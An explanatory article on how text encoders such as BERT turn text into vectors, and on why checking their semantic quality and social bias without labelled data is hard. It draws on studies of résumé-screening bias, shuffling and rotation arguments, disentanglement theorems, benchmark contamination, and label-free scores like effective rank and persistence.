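# Checking unsupervised language representations for bias and meaning without labelled data

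## How text becomes vectors and what a check of them would show

A text encoder is a model that turns text into a list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors, so that a computer can compare two documents by comparing their numbers. Search engines, recommendation systems and document classifiers rely on these vectors. Many encoders descend from BERT, which Google released in 2018 and trained on raw text without human-labelled answers. Checking an encoder means finding out whether its vectors reflect meaning and whether they also carry social prejudices from its training text.

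A firm with 500 applications for an accountant's post might run the job description and every application through an encoder, score each application by how close its vector lies to that of the job description, and pass the top tenth to a recruiter. The firm may also want to search its own contracts, so that a lawyer who types "who pays if the goods arrive damaged" gets back the clauses with the nearest vectors. The firm has no labels for either task, meaning human judgements of the right answer for particular texts. Nobody has marked which applicants deserve an interview or which clause answers which question, so the firm cannot simply count the encoder's mistakes. *FLARE* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) names legal contracts, medical records and financial reports as typical unlabelled collections, and notes that labelling them takes much time and expert knowledge.

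### How BERT learns

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Each token's starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its position in the text, and which of two joined passages it belongs to. Each vector has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT and 1,024 in the larger.

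These vectors then pass through a series of layers, 12 in the smaller model and 24 in the larger. Each layer uses self-attention, which mixes each token's vector with a weighted share of the other tokens' vectors, on both sides of it. The model computes the weights from the vectors themselves. After the last layer, each token still has one vector, but that vector now depends on the whole passage.

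The model learns by predicting masked words. The training program picks 15 per cent of the token positions at random and, in most cases, hides the token. The model uses the final vector at each chosen position to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Training tries to reduce the loss, −log p, where p is the probability given to the original token. In "The tenant shall pay the ___ on the first of each month", a model that gives "rent" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Over many such predictions, training adjusts the model's 110 million parameters (340 million in the larger version).

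Some later tests reuse this task, so it matters that the program puts a mask marker in the chosen position only 80 per cent of the time. It inserts a random token 10 per cent of the time and leaves the original in place the other 10 per cent. Devlin and colleagues did this because the marker never appears when people later use the model on ordinary text. They also trained BERT to judge whether one passage really followed another. The training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. Nobody had to annotate it, because the answers to both tasks come from the text itself.

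BERT produces contextual embeddings, in which a word's vector changes with the sentence around it. For example, "party" gets different vectors in "the party shall deliver the goods" and "the office party". Older systems such as GloVe and fastText produce static embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector.

### From token vectors to a similarity score

To compare whole documents, the firm needs one vector per text, which pooling produces. Mean pooling averages the token vectors at each position in the vector, while max pooling keeps the largest value at each position. Another option is to use the vector of a special token that BERT adds to the front of every input.

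The usual way to compare two pooled vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. The score ranges from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions to 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, and it is 0 for vectors at a right angle.

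Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of hundreds. The job description has the vector (4, 3), and two applications have (3, 4) and (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The first application's score is (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The second's is (4×4 − 3×3) / 25 = 0.28, an angle of about 74 degrees, so the first application ranks higher. Doubling the first application's vector to (6, 8) would leave its score at 0.96, because cosine similarity does not depend on vector length.

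Masked-word prediction does not require the cosine between pooled vectors to track similarity in meaning, and for BERT it tracked it poorly. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared cosine scores with human ratings of sentence similarity on seven standard datasets. It measured agreement by rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two orderings of the same items match, and multiplied the result by 100. Averaged static vectors from GloVe, an older and much weaker model, scored 61.32, while averaged BERT vectors scored only 54.81 and the vector of BERT's special front token 29.19. Devlin and colleagues had warned that the front token's vector does not represent a sentence meaningfully without further training.

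Reimers and Gurevych supplied that training. They ran pairs of sentences through two copies of BERT with the same parameters, pooled the output for each sentence into one vector, and trained the model to tell whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation rose to 74.89. The training used about a million sentence pairs that people had labelled, so an encoder can depend a good deal on human labels even when its user has no labelled data.

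### Encoders in 2026

Most current encoders add contrastive training, which works directly on similarity scores. The training data consist of matched pairs, such as a question q and a passage d⁺ that answers it, together with passages d⁻ that do not. In simplified form the loss for one pair is

−log [ exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) / ( exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(q, d⁻)/τ) ) ]

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in score. The loss falls when the matched pair moves closer together and the mismatched ones move apart. Developers add "hard negatives", passages that resemble the right answer but do not answer the question, because easy mismatches soon have little left to teach.

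Many of the strongest encoders start from a large language model instead of BERT. *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the parameters of Google's Gemini, lets every token attend in both directions and averages the token vectors. The model is then trained contrastively, first on pairs of web page titles and passages and then on more carefully chosen data. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the one-directional attention of a text-generating model, in which each token draws only on those before it. It uses the last token's vector instead of an average because only that token has access to the whole text. Users can put a task instruction in front of a query, so the vector for the same question can change with the stated task.

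The Qwen3 team also used a language model to generate about 150 million training pairs. A regularity in such an encoder may therefore come from text that another model generated or from text that people wrote.

Which texts count as similar depends on this training. In *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, Baidya (2026) observes that a model trained to bring paraphrases together may not place a question near its correct answer, since the two may share few words, as in the example of the lawyer and the damaged goods. In Baidya's comparison, models built for sentence similarity did fairly well on similarity benchmarks but badly at retrieval, the task of finding the right document for a query.

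Encoders are still used even though chatbots can now read documents directly. Zhang and colleagues list uses including web search, question answering, recommendation and systems that fetch documents for a language model. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) tested 26 encoders against ten large language models on 37 tasks. The best language model scored 77.6 and the best encoder 77.2, a difference within statistical noise, but one pass through the tasks cost $154 with the language model and $0.11 with the encoder. The language models were better at retrieval that needs reasoning. The encoders were better at classification, but they had labelled examples to match against and the language models had none, so this result is weak evidence of how the two would compare for a firm without labels.

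### How habits of the training text enter the vectors

A model trained to predict hidden words learns whatever in the surrounding text helps it predict them. "Lease" and "tenancy agreement" appear near the same words (rent, landlord, deposit, notice), so giving them similar vectors improves its predictions. This similarity is useful because it lets a lawyer who searches for one term find clauses that use the other, even though no one labelled the two terms as near-synonyms.

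The same mechanism works on sentences about people. Suppose the training text has many sentences like "The nurse said that ___ was tired", with "she" in the gap in 80 per cent of them and "he" in the rest. If the model gives "she" the probability p, its average loss is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.8. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportion in the text. Since the model computes p from the vector at the gap, and self-attention builds that vector partly from the vector for "nurse", the association between "nurse" and "she" must be encoded somewhere in the vectors. The model learns it in the same way as the link between "tenant" and "rent". If a firm used these vectors to rank applications for nursing posts, the association could keep a man from getting an interview.

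Deleting obviously gendered words from a text does not remove all the information about gender from its vectors. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) trained a classifier to predict applicants' gender from embedded biographies and a few structured CV fields, using 24,000 synthetic CVs balanced between men and women. With BERT's vectors, the classifier was right 99.0 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 77.4 per cent when names, pronouns and titles were removed, but guessing would give only 50 per cent. With the other eight encoders, including static ones, accuracy after the removal was between 74.5 and 80.2 per cent. Real CVs are messier and may contain more clues to gender, or different ones.

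### Three questions a check may ask

Semantic correctness is the degree to which distances and directions among embeddings match differences in what the texts mean. A contract search, for example, needs to separate "The supplier shall bear the cost" from "The supplier shall not bear the cost", even though the two sentences share nearly every word. How much meaning embeddings should capture is debatable, and *Position* (2025) argues that they should capture what a text implies as well as what it states. A reference letter that praises only an applicant's punctuality, for instance, implies an unfavourable judgement despite its favourable wording.

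Associative bias is a systematic link, in the vectors or in the word probabilities, between a social group and some attribute, for instance if "accountant" lies closer to men's names than to women's. Researchers look for it with association tests, which compare the closeness of sets of words. Encoding gender is not in itself associative bias. "She is an accountant" and "he is an accountant" differ in meaning, so a semantically correct encoder should give them different vectors. The difference becomes a bias when it is associated with something like competence or suitability for a job. The 77.4 per cent above shows that gender is recoverable from the biographies, which is a precondition for harm but not yet evidence of it.

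*Does the system that uses the vectors treat groups unequally?* Unequal treatment is a difference in a system's decisions or error rates between social groups. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested for it in a hiring case almost identical to the one described above. They used three encoders built from a large language model to compare 554 résumés with 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They added names typical of Black or white men or women to each résumé, always with the surname Williams, and ranked the résumés by cosine similarity to each job description.

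The encoders passed a coarse check of meaning, scoring résumés from the same occupation as the job description 0.0437 higher on average than other résumés. This shows that they can tell accountants from teachers, but not that they can tell a good accountant from a poor one.

The encoders did not treat the groups equally. For each combination of encoder and occupation, Wilson and Caliskan took the top 10 per cent of résumés for each job description and tested whether the groups appeared there equally often. Their later account, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), reports that white-associated names did better in 85.1 per cent of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6 per cent. Men's names did better in 51.9 per cent and women's in 11.1 per cent. Black men's names never did better than white men's names in direct comparisons.

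The résumés were otherwise identical, so qualifications cannot explain these gaps, but it is less clear what about the names produces them. To mirror the US population, the main experiment used white names that were about five and a half times as common in a large text collection as the Black men's names. The 2024 paper reports that matching name frequencies differently can reverse which race most tests favour, so some of the effect may come from how common a name is in text. The outcome is the same for the rejected applicant, but someone trying to repair the encoder would need to know the cause.

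A small shift in a vector can change a decision. In the two-number example, suppose one name moves the application's vector from (3, 4) to (3.2, 3.9) and another moves it to (2.8, 4.1). The scores become 0.97 and 0.95. If the cut-off for an interview falls between them, the name determines whether the applicant gets one.

Unequal treatment can also enter after the encoder has produced its vectors. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained models to predict hiring scores that had a gender bias built in, as past decisions in a real firm might. They then took the 100 best candidates by unbiased scores and checked how many the model also ranked in its top 100. With BERT's vectors of the original biographies, the model's top 100 included 92 per cent of the men in that group and 39 per cent of the women. With names, pronouns and titles removed, the figures were 82 and 67 per cent. The encoder and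 the biased scores were the same both times, but removing these words made it harder for the model to use gender to reproduce the scores.

An encoder that strongly links gender with occupation may do no harm when a firm uses it to search supply contracts that mention no individuals, but the same encoder may keep people from getting interviews if the firm uses it on job applications. Legal duties also depend mostly on the use. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment as high-risk and requires bias mitigation, transparency and human oversight for recruitment systems.

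## Why missing labels make validation hard

Without labels, the firm has only the texts, their vectors and whatever figures the developer published about training. It cannot compare its encoder's ranking of applications with recruiters' judgements, either overall or for each social group.

### A low training loss

The training loss can be computed without labels, but choosing between models by loss alone can favour the one with the stronger stereotype. As the earlier example about nurses showed, a model lowers its loss by matching the text, stereotypes included. A model that gives "she" the text's own proportion, 0.8, has an average loss of 0.50 on those gaps, while one that gives "she" and "he" equal probabilities has a loss of 0.69.

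In *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) found a similar pattern in real models. Each of their 16,995 test items offers three ways to fill a blank or continue a text. One fits a stereotype, one goes against it and one makes no sense. They measured how often a model gave a sensible option a higher probability than the senseless one, and how often it gave the stereotype a higher probability than its opposite. From the smallest to the largest of three sizes of GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI, the first figure rose from 83.6 to 85.9 to 88.3 per cent, and the second from 56.4 to 58.2 to 60.1 per cent. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) likewise reports that larger models made fewer mistakes about gender, but that their mistakes followed the stereotype more often, in some cases by 20 to 1.

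A low loss does not guarantee useful vectors. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known grammar rules so that they could compute the lowest possible loss. It was 3.196 rather than zero because even this text is not fully predictable. They then trained a small classifier on each model's vectors to recover a grammatical category used to generate the sentence. With a normally trained model, whose loss was 3.204, the classifier was right 89.9 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 83.1 per cent with a second model that had the same architecture and a loss of 3.206, but that they had deliberately trained to do badly on later tasks. Accuracy was lowest, at 71.2 per cent, with a lookup table that used the exact word probabilities as its vectors and so had the lowest possible loss.

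This can happen because the loss depends only on the model's predictions, and many arrangements of vectors produce the same predictions. The experiment used simplified text, and Liu and colleagues note that in ordinary practice a lower loss usually goes with better results on later tasks. A high loss is still a warning sign. Comparing the losses of encoders trained in different ways is riskier. *PMI-Masking* (2020), which compared several ways to choose which words to hide, found that a model's success at predicting single words did not correlate with its performance on later tasks.

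### Shuffling the vectors

Many researchers have proposed scores that use only the vectors, such as a measure of how evenly they spread through the space. All such scores have a limit that three short sentences can demonstrate.

| Sentence | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| The goods arrived damaged. | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| The delivery was broken. | (3, 4) | (4, −3) |
| The office closes at noon. | (4, −3) | (3, 4) |

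Encoder A gives the two sentences about damaged goods a cosine similarity of 0.96, and gives the first of them and the sentence about office hours 0.28. Encoder B produces the same three vectors but swaps those of the second damaged-goods sentence and the office-hours sentence. With encoder B, a lawyer who searched for damaged goods would get the sentence about office hours first.

The stable rank, one of the measures in Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi (2023), *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation*, uses only the vectors. It divides their total squared length by the part that lies along the most heavily used direction, so a value near 1 means that the vectors lie close to a single line. Each of the three vectors here has a squared length of 25, so the total is 75. The most heavily used direction is that of (4, 3), and the squared lengths along it are 25, 23.04 and 1.96, which add up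 to 50. The stable rank is therefore 75/50 = 1.5 for both encoder A and encoder B, because the calculation never uses the sentences.

The same is true for any number of texts. Let the vectors be the rows of a matrix X. Assigning them to different texts multiplies X by a permutation matrix P, which reorders the rows and has the property that PᵀP is the identity matrix. Therefore

(PX)ᵀ(PX) = XᵀPᵀPX = XᵀX

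and any score computed from XᵀX, as the stable rank is, stays the same. Other scores use the similarities between all pairs of vectors, or the distances from each vector to its nearest neighbours. Shuffling changes the order of these numbers but not their values. These types cover the scores compared by Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*. The number of ways to assign 500 vectors to the firm's 500 applications has more than 1,100 digits. Nearly all of those assignments are nonsense, and they all get the same score.

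No sensible training method would produce a shuffled encoder, and among encoders that people actually train, a vectors-only score may well rise and fall with quality. Arputharaj and colleagues found such correlations among 260 image models, although their strength depended on the architecture and the training method. *Topological Metric for Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2025) reports good results for another score on financial and user-behaviour data. But researchers needed labelled tests to discover these correlations. A firm that relies on one still depends on those labels indirectly, and assumes that its own encoder and texts resemble the models and data in the study.

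### Rotating the space

Suppose now that every text keeps its own vector, but someone rotates the whole space. A rotation matrix Q has the property that QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so for any two vectors a and b

(Qa) · (Qb) = aᵀQᵀQb = a · b

Lengths stay the same for the same reason, and so does every cosine.

Suppose a model represents "He is an accountant" as the vector (3, 4) and "She is an accountant" as (−3, 4). Their cosine similarity is (−9 + 16)/25 = 0.28. The vectors differ only in the first number, so that number seems to stand for gender. Rotating every vector by 90 degrees changes (x, y) into (−y, x), so the two sentences become (−4, 3) and (−4, −3). Their cosine similarity is still 0.28, and any search or ranking by cosine gives the same results, but the vectors now differ only in the second number.

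An analyst therefore cannot tell from the geometry alone which direction represents gender. Someone who has read the two sentences and knows that one contains "he" and the other "she" can subtract one vector from the other to get a gender direction, which rotates with the space. An analyst who has only the vectors might find that they vary most along a certain direction, but that direction could reflect gender, formality or the length of the application.

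At least for static embeddings, each training run leaves the space with a random orientation, as *Word Embeddings* (2020) explains. Researchers can therefore compare runs only by quantities that rotation does not affect, such as cosines.

Even the cosines of static embeddings are partly arbitrary, according to *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019). Models such as GloVe learn a matrix V of word vectors and a matrix U of context vectors, and the training objective depends only on the product UV. For any invertible matrix C, the matrices UC⁻¹ and CV have the same product, so they fit the text equally well. If C is a rotation, the cosines stay the same, but C can also stretch the space, which changes them. For example, if C doubles the first number of every word vector, (4, 3) and (4, −3) become (8, 3) and (8, −3), and their cosine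 rises from 0.28 to 0.75, so two words that looked dissimilar now look similar.

This proof does not apply directly to BERT, but it shows how a model can predict words well while its cosine similarities reflect meaning poorly, as BERT's did in Reimers and Gurevych's comparison. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing the probabilities that models assign to each pair of words occurring together, which do not depend on C. But this comparison measures fit to the text, so it has the same weakness as the training loss.

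### The theorem on disentangled representations

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem based on a similar idea in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. In a disentangled representation, each underlying factor in the data has its own place in the vector. If the firm had a disentangled representation of job applications, changing the applicant's gender might alter one number and changing the years of experience another. Auditing would be much easier, because the firm could look at the number for gender or delete it.

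The theorem assumes that each observation x is generated in two steps. First, d independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) are drawn, and then x is drawn from a distribution that depends on z. The theorem states that if d is greater than 1, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though every component of f(z) depends on every component of z.

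The proof constructs f as follows:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which gives independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. Every new number is now a mixture of all the old ones. The covariance matrix is AAᵀ, which is the identity, so the mixtures are again independent standard normal variables.
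4. Reverse steps 2 and 1 to return to the original scale.

With two factors that are already standard normal, only the third step matters, and one choice of A gives

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Suppose that z₁ is an applicant's experience and z₂ is the formality of the writing. A world whose basic factors were u₁ and u₂, each a mixture of z₁ and z₂, could produce the same applications with the same frequencies. An encoder that separates either pair of factors mixes the other, and we cannot tell from the texts which pair is the real one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that this result holds even with infinite data, so more text would not help.

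The same ambiguity arises with transformations more complex than plain rotations. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two factors spread evenly over a square. Each point inside a central disc is turned by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The points still cover the square evenly, but the factors are now mixed. The paper used this example against a published theorem that appeared to show that such factors could be recovered from observations alone, and an assumption was then added to the theorem.

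The theorem of Locatello and colleagues concerns only the separation of underlying factors, so it does not rule out all evaluation without labels. For example, a tester who checks whether two paraphrases get similar vectors uses knowledge of the texts beyond how often each occurs, so the theorem does not apply. The theorem also covers arbitrary data, while real data may have structure that a well-chosen model can exploit. Because f is one-to-one, mixing the factors does not destroy information, and a classifier trained with some labels might still separate them.

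Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images, but none of the scores they could compute without labels reliably identified the models that separated the factors well. Settings that had worked on one set of images did at least as well as a random choice on another set in only 59.3 per cent of trials. An extended study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), raised the number of models to over 14,000 and came to the same conclusion. This evidence applies only indirectly to text, because text has no agreed list of factors comparable to the position or colour of an object in an image.

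### The oracle problem

Software testers can also lack a right answer to test against. A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct, and the difficulty of obtaining one is called the oracle problem. The oracle for a program that squares numbers is easy to write, because it only checks that the output equals the input times itself. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to 1978 and survey what can serve as an oracle, including formal specifications, earlier versions of the program and obvious failures such as crashes. When none of these is adequate, a person has to judge the output.

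A lawyer cannot look at the 768 numbers an encoder produces for "The tenant shall pay the rent" and tell whether they represent the clause correctly. The lawyer can judge instead whether two clauses mean the same thing, but those judgements are the labels that the firm does not have.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The shuffling argument implies that a score computed only from the vectors cannot be both. Encoders A and B get the same score, so the firm must either accept both, including the bad one, or reject both, including the good one.

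Testers can learn more by checking relations between outputs. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For instance, a sentiment classifier should give the same answer for a film review and its paraphrase. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models, using 36 relations, and the average failure rate was 18 per cent.

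But when the group examined 937 failures by hand, only about 62 per cent were real errors. Edits can accidentally change the meaning, and two different outputs can both be acceptable. The group also used a BERT-based similarity score to decide whether two outputs matched, and Terragni acknowledges that this score in effect became part of the oracle. This is a particular problem when the system under test is also an encoder, because the tester needs a reason to trust one encoder's similarities before using them to check another's.

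### Deciding what counts as bias

People usually agree on whether two clauses mean the same thing, but they may not agree on what an unbiased encoder would do. The model that gives "she" a probability of 0.8 in the sentences about nurses matches its training text exactly. If 90 per cent of the country's nurses were women, it would understate the link between nursing and women. If a job title should have no effect on the pronoun, the right probability is 0.5 and the model is badly biased. More data could make the training-text and workforce figures more precise, but could not determine which of the three standards to use. That choice depends on the purpose of the system and on what people consider fair.

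Nadeem and colleagues chose a standard of no preference, so their ideal model favours the stereotype in exactly half of the test items. They admit that this can be awkward, because it requires a model to treat "delicious" and "disgusting" as equally likely descriptions of a chef's food. Their data also depend on the judgement of particular people. Crowdworkers in the United States wrote the options, and an item stayed in the test only if at least three of five other workers agreed on how to classify each option.

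Even if everyone accepts the standard, a score may not measure what its name suggests. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity. Nadeem and colleagues included a baseline that always picks the option with the more negative sentiment, whichever group the sentence is about. It chose the stereotype 60.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.1 per cent for the largest GPT-2 model they tested. A score of about 60 could come from stereotypes about groups or from a general tendency towards negative words.

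A score near 50 is ambiguous too. The smaller version of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, scored 50.5, while the smaller BERT scored 58.3. But RoBERTa put a sensible option above the senseless one only 68.2 per cent of the time, compared with 85.4 per cent for BERT. It may have weaker stereotypes, or it may just be worse at the task, because random guessing also gives a score of 50. To correct for this, Nadeem and colleagues combine the two figures:

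combined score = m × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

where m is the percentage of sensible choices and s the percentage of stereotyped ones. BERT then comes out ahead, by 71.2 to 67.5. The formula rewards a model for being both competent and neutral, so it does not answer the narrower question of which model is less biased.

To establish construct validity, researchers need evidence beyond the bias score itself, such as evidence that encoders with higher scores also lead to more unequal decisions about people. Gathering this evidence requires labels, or at least records of decisions.

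### What can stand in for labels

A useful test without labels has to draw on some other knowledge, though that knowledge can be quite modest. Ghosh and colleagues list several kinds of extra information that researchers have used to make hidden factors recoverable, such as an additional variable recorded with each observation, the order of observations in time, or several views of the same thing. For text, a translation could serve as a second view, and links between the users who wrote the texts as an additional variable.

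Each substitute for labels also rests on an assumption that the tester has to defend for the texts being tested. Nadeem and colleagues point out, for example, that earlier association tests need a list of attribute words in advance. Such a test can miss a bias if its designers did not think to list the relevant words.

| Substitute for labels | What it supplies | What the tester must assume |
|---|---|---|
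| Expert word lists | Words that represent a group or an attribute, such as women's names or words for competence | The words represent the group and attribute in these texts, and the lists cover the biases that matter |
| Edits of known effect | Pairs of texts with a controlled difference | The edit changes only what the tester intended, and the tester knows how the vectors should respond |
| Side data, such as links between users | Connections recorded separately from the text | Linked users are alike in the property under test, and the links do not themselves reflect a bias |
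| Another model's judgement | Machine-made labels | The other model is usually right and does not share the encoder's errors and biases |
| Nothing but the vectors | The shape of the cloud of vectors | Good encoders produce a recognisable shape, and a link that others confirmed with labels also holds for this encoder and these texts |

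## Comparing encoders on unlabelled text

A firm that needs an encoder for its contracts will probably start with a public leaderboard, which uses data that other people have already labelled. The best known is MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which ranks encoders on labelled tasks such as retrieval, classification and clustering. Its multilingual extension, MMTEB, has more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. A high rank shows that an encoder works well on those tasks, but the firm's contracts may differ from the benchmark's texts, and the encoder's training data may have included the tasks.

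### Why a leaderboard may mislead

*FinMTEB* (Tang and Yang, 2025) is a financial counterpart to MTEB built from 64 datasets. One of its tasks compares similarity scores with human ratings of pairs of financial texts. Counting how often each word appears in each text gave a rank correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, while no neural encoder scored above 0.44. Tang and Yang attribute this partly to the standard passages in annual reports. Contracts also contain many standard passages, so the firm should include word counting in any comparison it makes.

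Tang and Yang also report that results on general benchmarks correlate only weakly with results on financial tasks. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they compared only seven general-purpose encoders and could have missed even a fairly strong relationship. Their main statistical test showed that scores depend heavily on the domain, but it would also detect a large effect if every encoder lost ten points on financial text, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Wei, Han and Yang, in *Adapting General-Purpose Embedding Models to Private Datasets Using Keyword-based Retrieval*, likewise report that general encoders become less effective on a company's private data, which often contain specialised terms.

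Leaked test data are the other problem. The maintainers of MTEB, Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, now publish a "zero-shot score" for each encoder:

z = 1 − (benchmark datasets the encoder trained on) / (all benchmark datasets)

An encoder that trained on 14 of 56 datasets would get a zero-shot score of 0.75, because it did not train on the other 42. Training on a dataset usually means using its training portion and not the test questions, but it still gives the encoder practice on very similar material. Chung and colleagues found that the highest-ranked encoders scored well because they had trained on benchmark tasks, and that some lower-ranked ones might do better on new text. The zero-shot score depends on developers disclosing their training data. At first the leaderboard showed only encoders with a perfect zero-shot score or unknown training data, and users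 complained that this punished honest developers.

Keeping some test data secret is a stronger remedy. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) describes a retrieval benchmark that combines public datasets with private ones that only the maintainers can see. Some encoders do notably worse on the private ones. The benchmark's legal texts are mostly statutes and court cases, not commercial contracts. About half of its datasets come from question-answering tests, where the question and answer often share words, and this may favour encoders that match keywords.

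It is less clear how often leaks change the order of a leaderboard. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared ordinary rankings of 47 language models with rankings that controlled for leaks by paraphrasing the questions. The rank correlation was 0.997, because the leaks had helped most models about equally. But Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that some newer models could reproduce complete test questions and answers, and that the ranking changed when these answers got no credit. Both papers tested models that generate text, but the uneven zero-shot scores on MTEB suggest that some encoders have also benefited from leaks much more than others.

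MTEB does not address bias, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge, so even a flawless ranking would not help with the job applications.

### Scores based on the shape of the vectors

The firm could instead run its own texts through each encoder and measure the shape of the resulting set of vectors. By the shuffling argument, no such score can measure whether each text has the right vector. A score might still correlate with quality among real encoders, and the common scores differ in which shape counts as good.

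Uniformity measures how evenly the vectors spread over a sphere after they are all scaled to length 1. The usual formula averages exp(−2|x − y|²) over all pairs of scaled vectors x and y, then takes the logarithm. Pairs that lie close together raise the average, so a lower value means a more even spread. IsoScore is a similar measure that doesn't scale the vectors to length 1. It is 1 when the vectors are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in every direction, and 0 when they vary along only one.

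An even spread rules out an encoder that gives every text nearly the same vector, but not one that gives each text a random direction. Those random vectors would be spread almost perfectly and still be useless. An uneven spread can also be correct. The firm's 500 applications are all for an accountant's post, so a good encoder should put many of them close together. Jiang and colleagues make the same objection to IsoScore, because texts on related subjects naturally form dense clusters.

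The silhouette score favours clusters. A clustering algorithm first sorts the vectors into groups. For each text, a is the average distance to the other texts in its group and b the average distance to the texts in the nearest other group. The text's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the silhouette is the average over all texts. A text with a = 0.4 and b = 0.8 scores 0.5. A high silhouette shows that the groups are compact and well separated, but contracts grouped by the law firm that drafted them could score as well as contracts grouped by subject.

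Effective rank measures how many directions the vectors really use. The calculation puts the vectors into a matrix, one row per text, and finds its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, and

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

If four directions have equal proportions, the effective rank is exactly 4. With proportions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is

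0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.280

and the effective rank is exp(1.280), or about 3.60. With proportions of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 the sum is only 0.168 and the effective rank is about 1.18. The second set of vectors has four numbers per text but comes close to using a single direction.

In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed a label-free test based on effective rank, which measures how many directions a model's vectors use. When the vectors use more directions, a simple classifier can separate the texts or images in more ways. They trained 110 image models with five methods and checked them on 11 labelled datasets. Among models trained with the same method, those with a higher effective rank generally did better, but some with the highest rank were not the best. They concluded that a high rank is necessary for good performance but does not guarantee it.

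Garrido and colleagues also warn against using effective rank to compare models trained by different methods, which is what the firm wants to do. The comparison is even less reliable because effective rank cannot exceed the number of entries in a vector, known as its dimension, so an encoder with 4,096 entries has a much higher maximum than one with 384. Effective rank also cannot exceed the number of texts. With 500 applications, the larger encoder's maximum falls to 500, whereas they used 25,600 images for each measurement.

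### Persistence

Effective rank can miss structure that does not lie along straight lines, such as a ring of points or several separate clumps. The Persistence score, which *Topological Metric for Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* introduced in December 2025, tries to capture it. The method connects any two vectors that lie within a certain distance of each other and then gradually increases that distance. Separate groups merge, and loops appear and later fill in. Each group or loop has a lifetime, from the distance at which it appears to the distance at which it disappears. The score adds up the lifetimes, separately for groups and for loops, and divides by the largest distance between any two vectors:

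Persistence = Σ (dᵢ − bᵢ) / maximum distance

where bᵢ and dᵢ are the distances at which feature i appears and disappears.

At distance 0, the vectors (4, 3), (3, 4) and (4, −3) from the shuffling example form three separate groups. The first two merge at a distance of 1.41, and the third joins them at 6. The final group never disappears, so it does not count. The largest distance between any two of the vectors is 7.07, so the score for groups is (1.41 + 6)/7.07 = 1.05.

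Persistence did well in its published tests on three sets of models, but none of them used text. The first set turned bank transactions into vectors for predicting customers' age and gender, the second did the same with online shopping behaviour, and the third learned from film ratings. Persistence had rank correlations with labelled results of 0.56, 0.84 and 0.76, compared with 0.53, 0.69 and 0.66 for effective rank. The models within each set were mostly variations on one or two designs, whereas the firm has to choose between quite different encoders.

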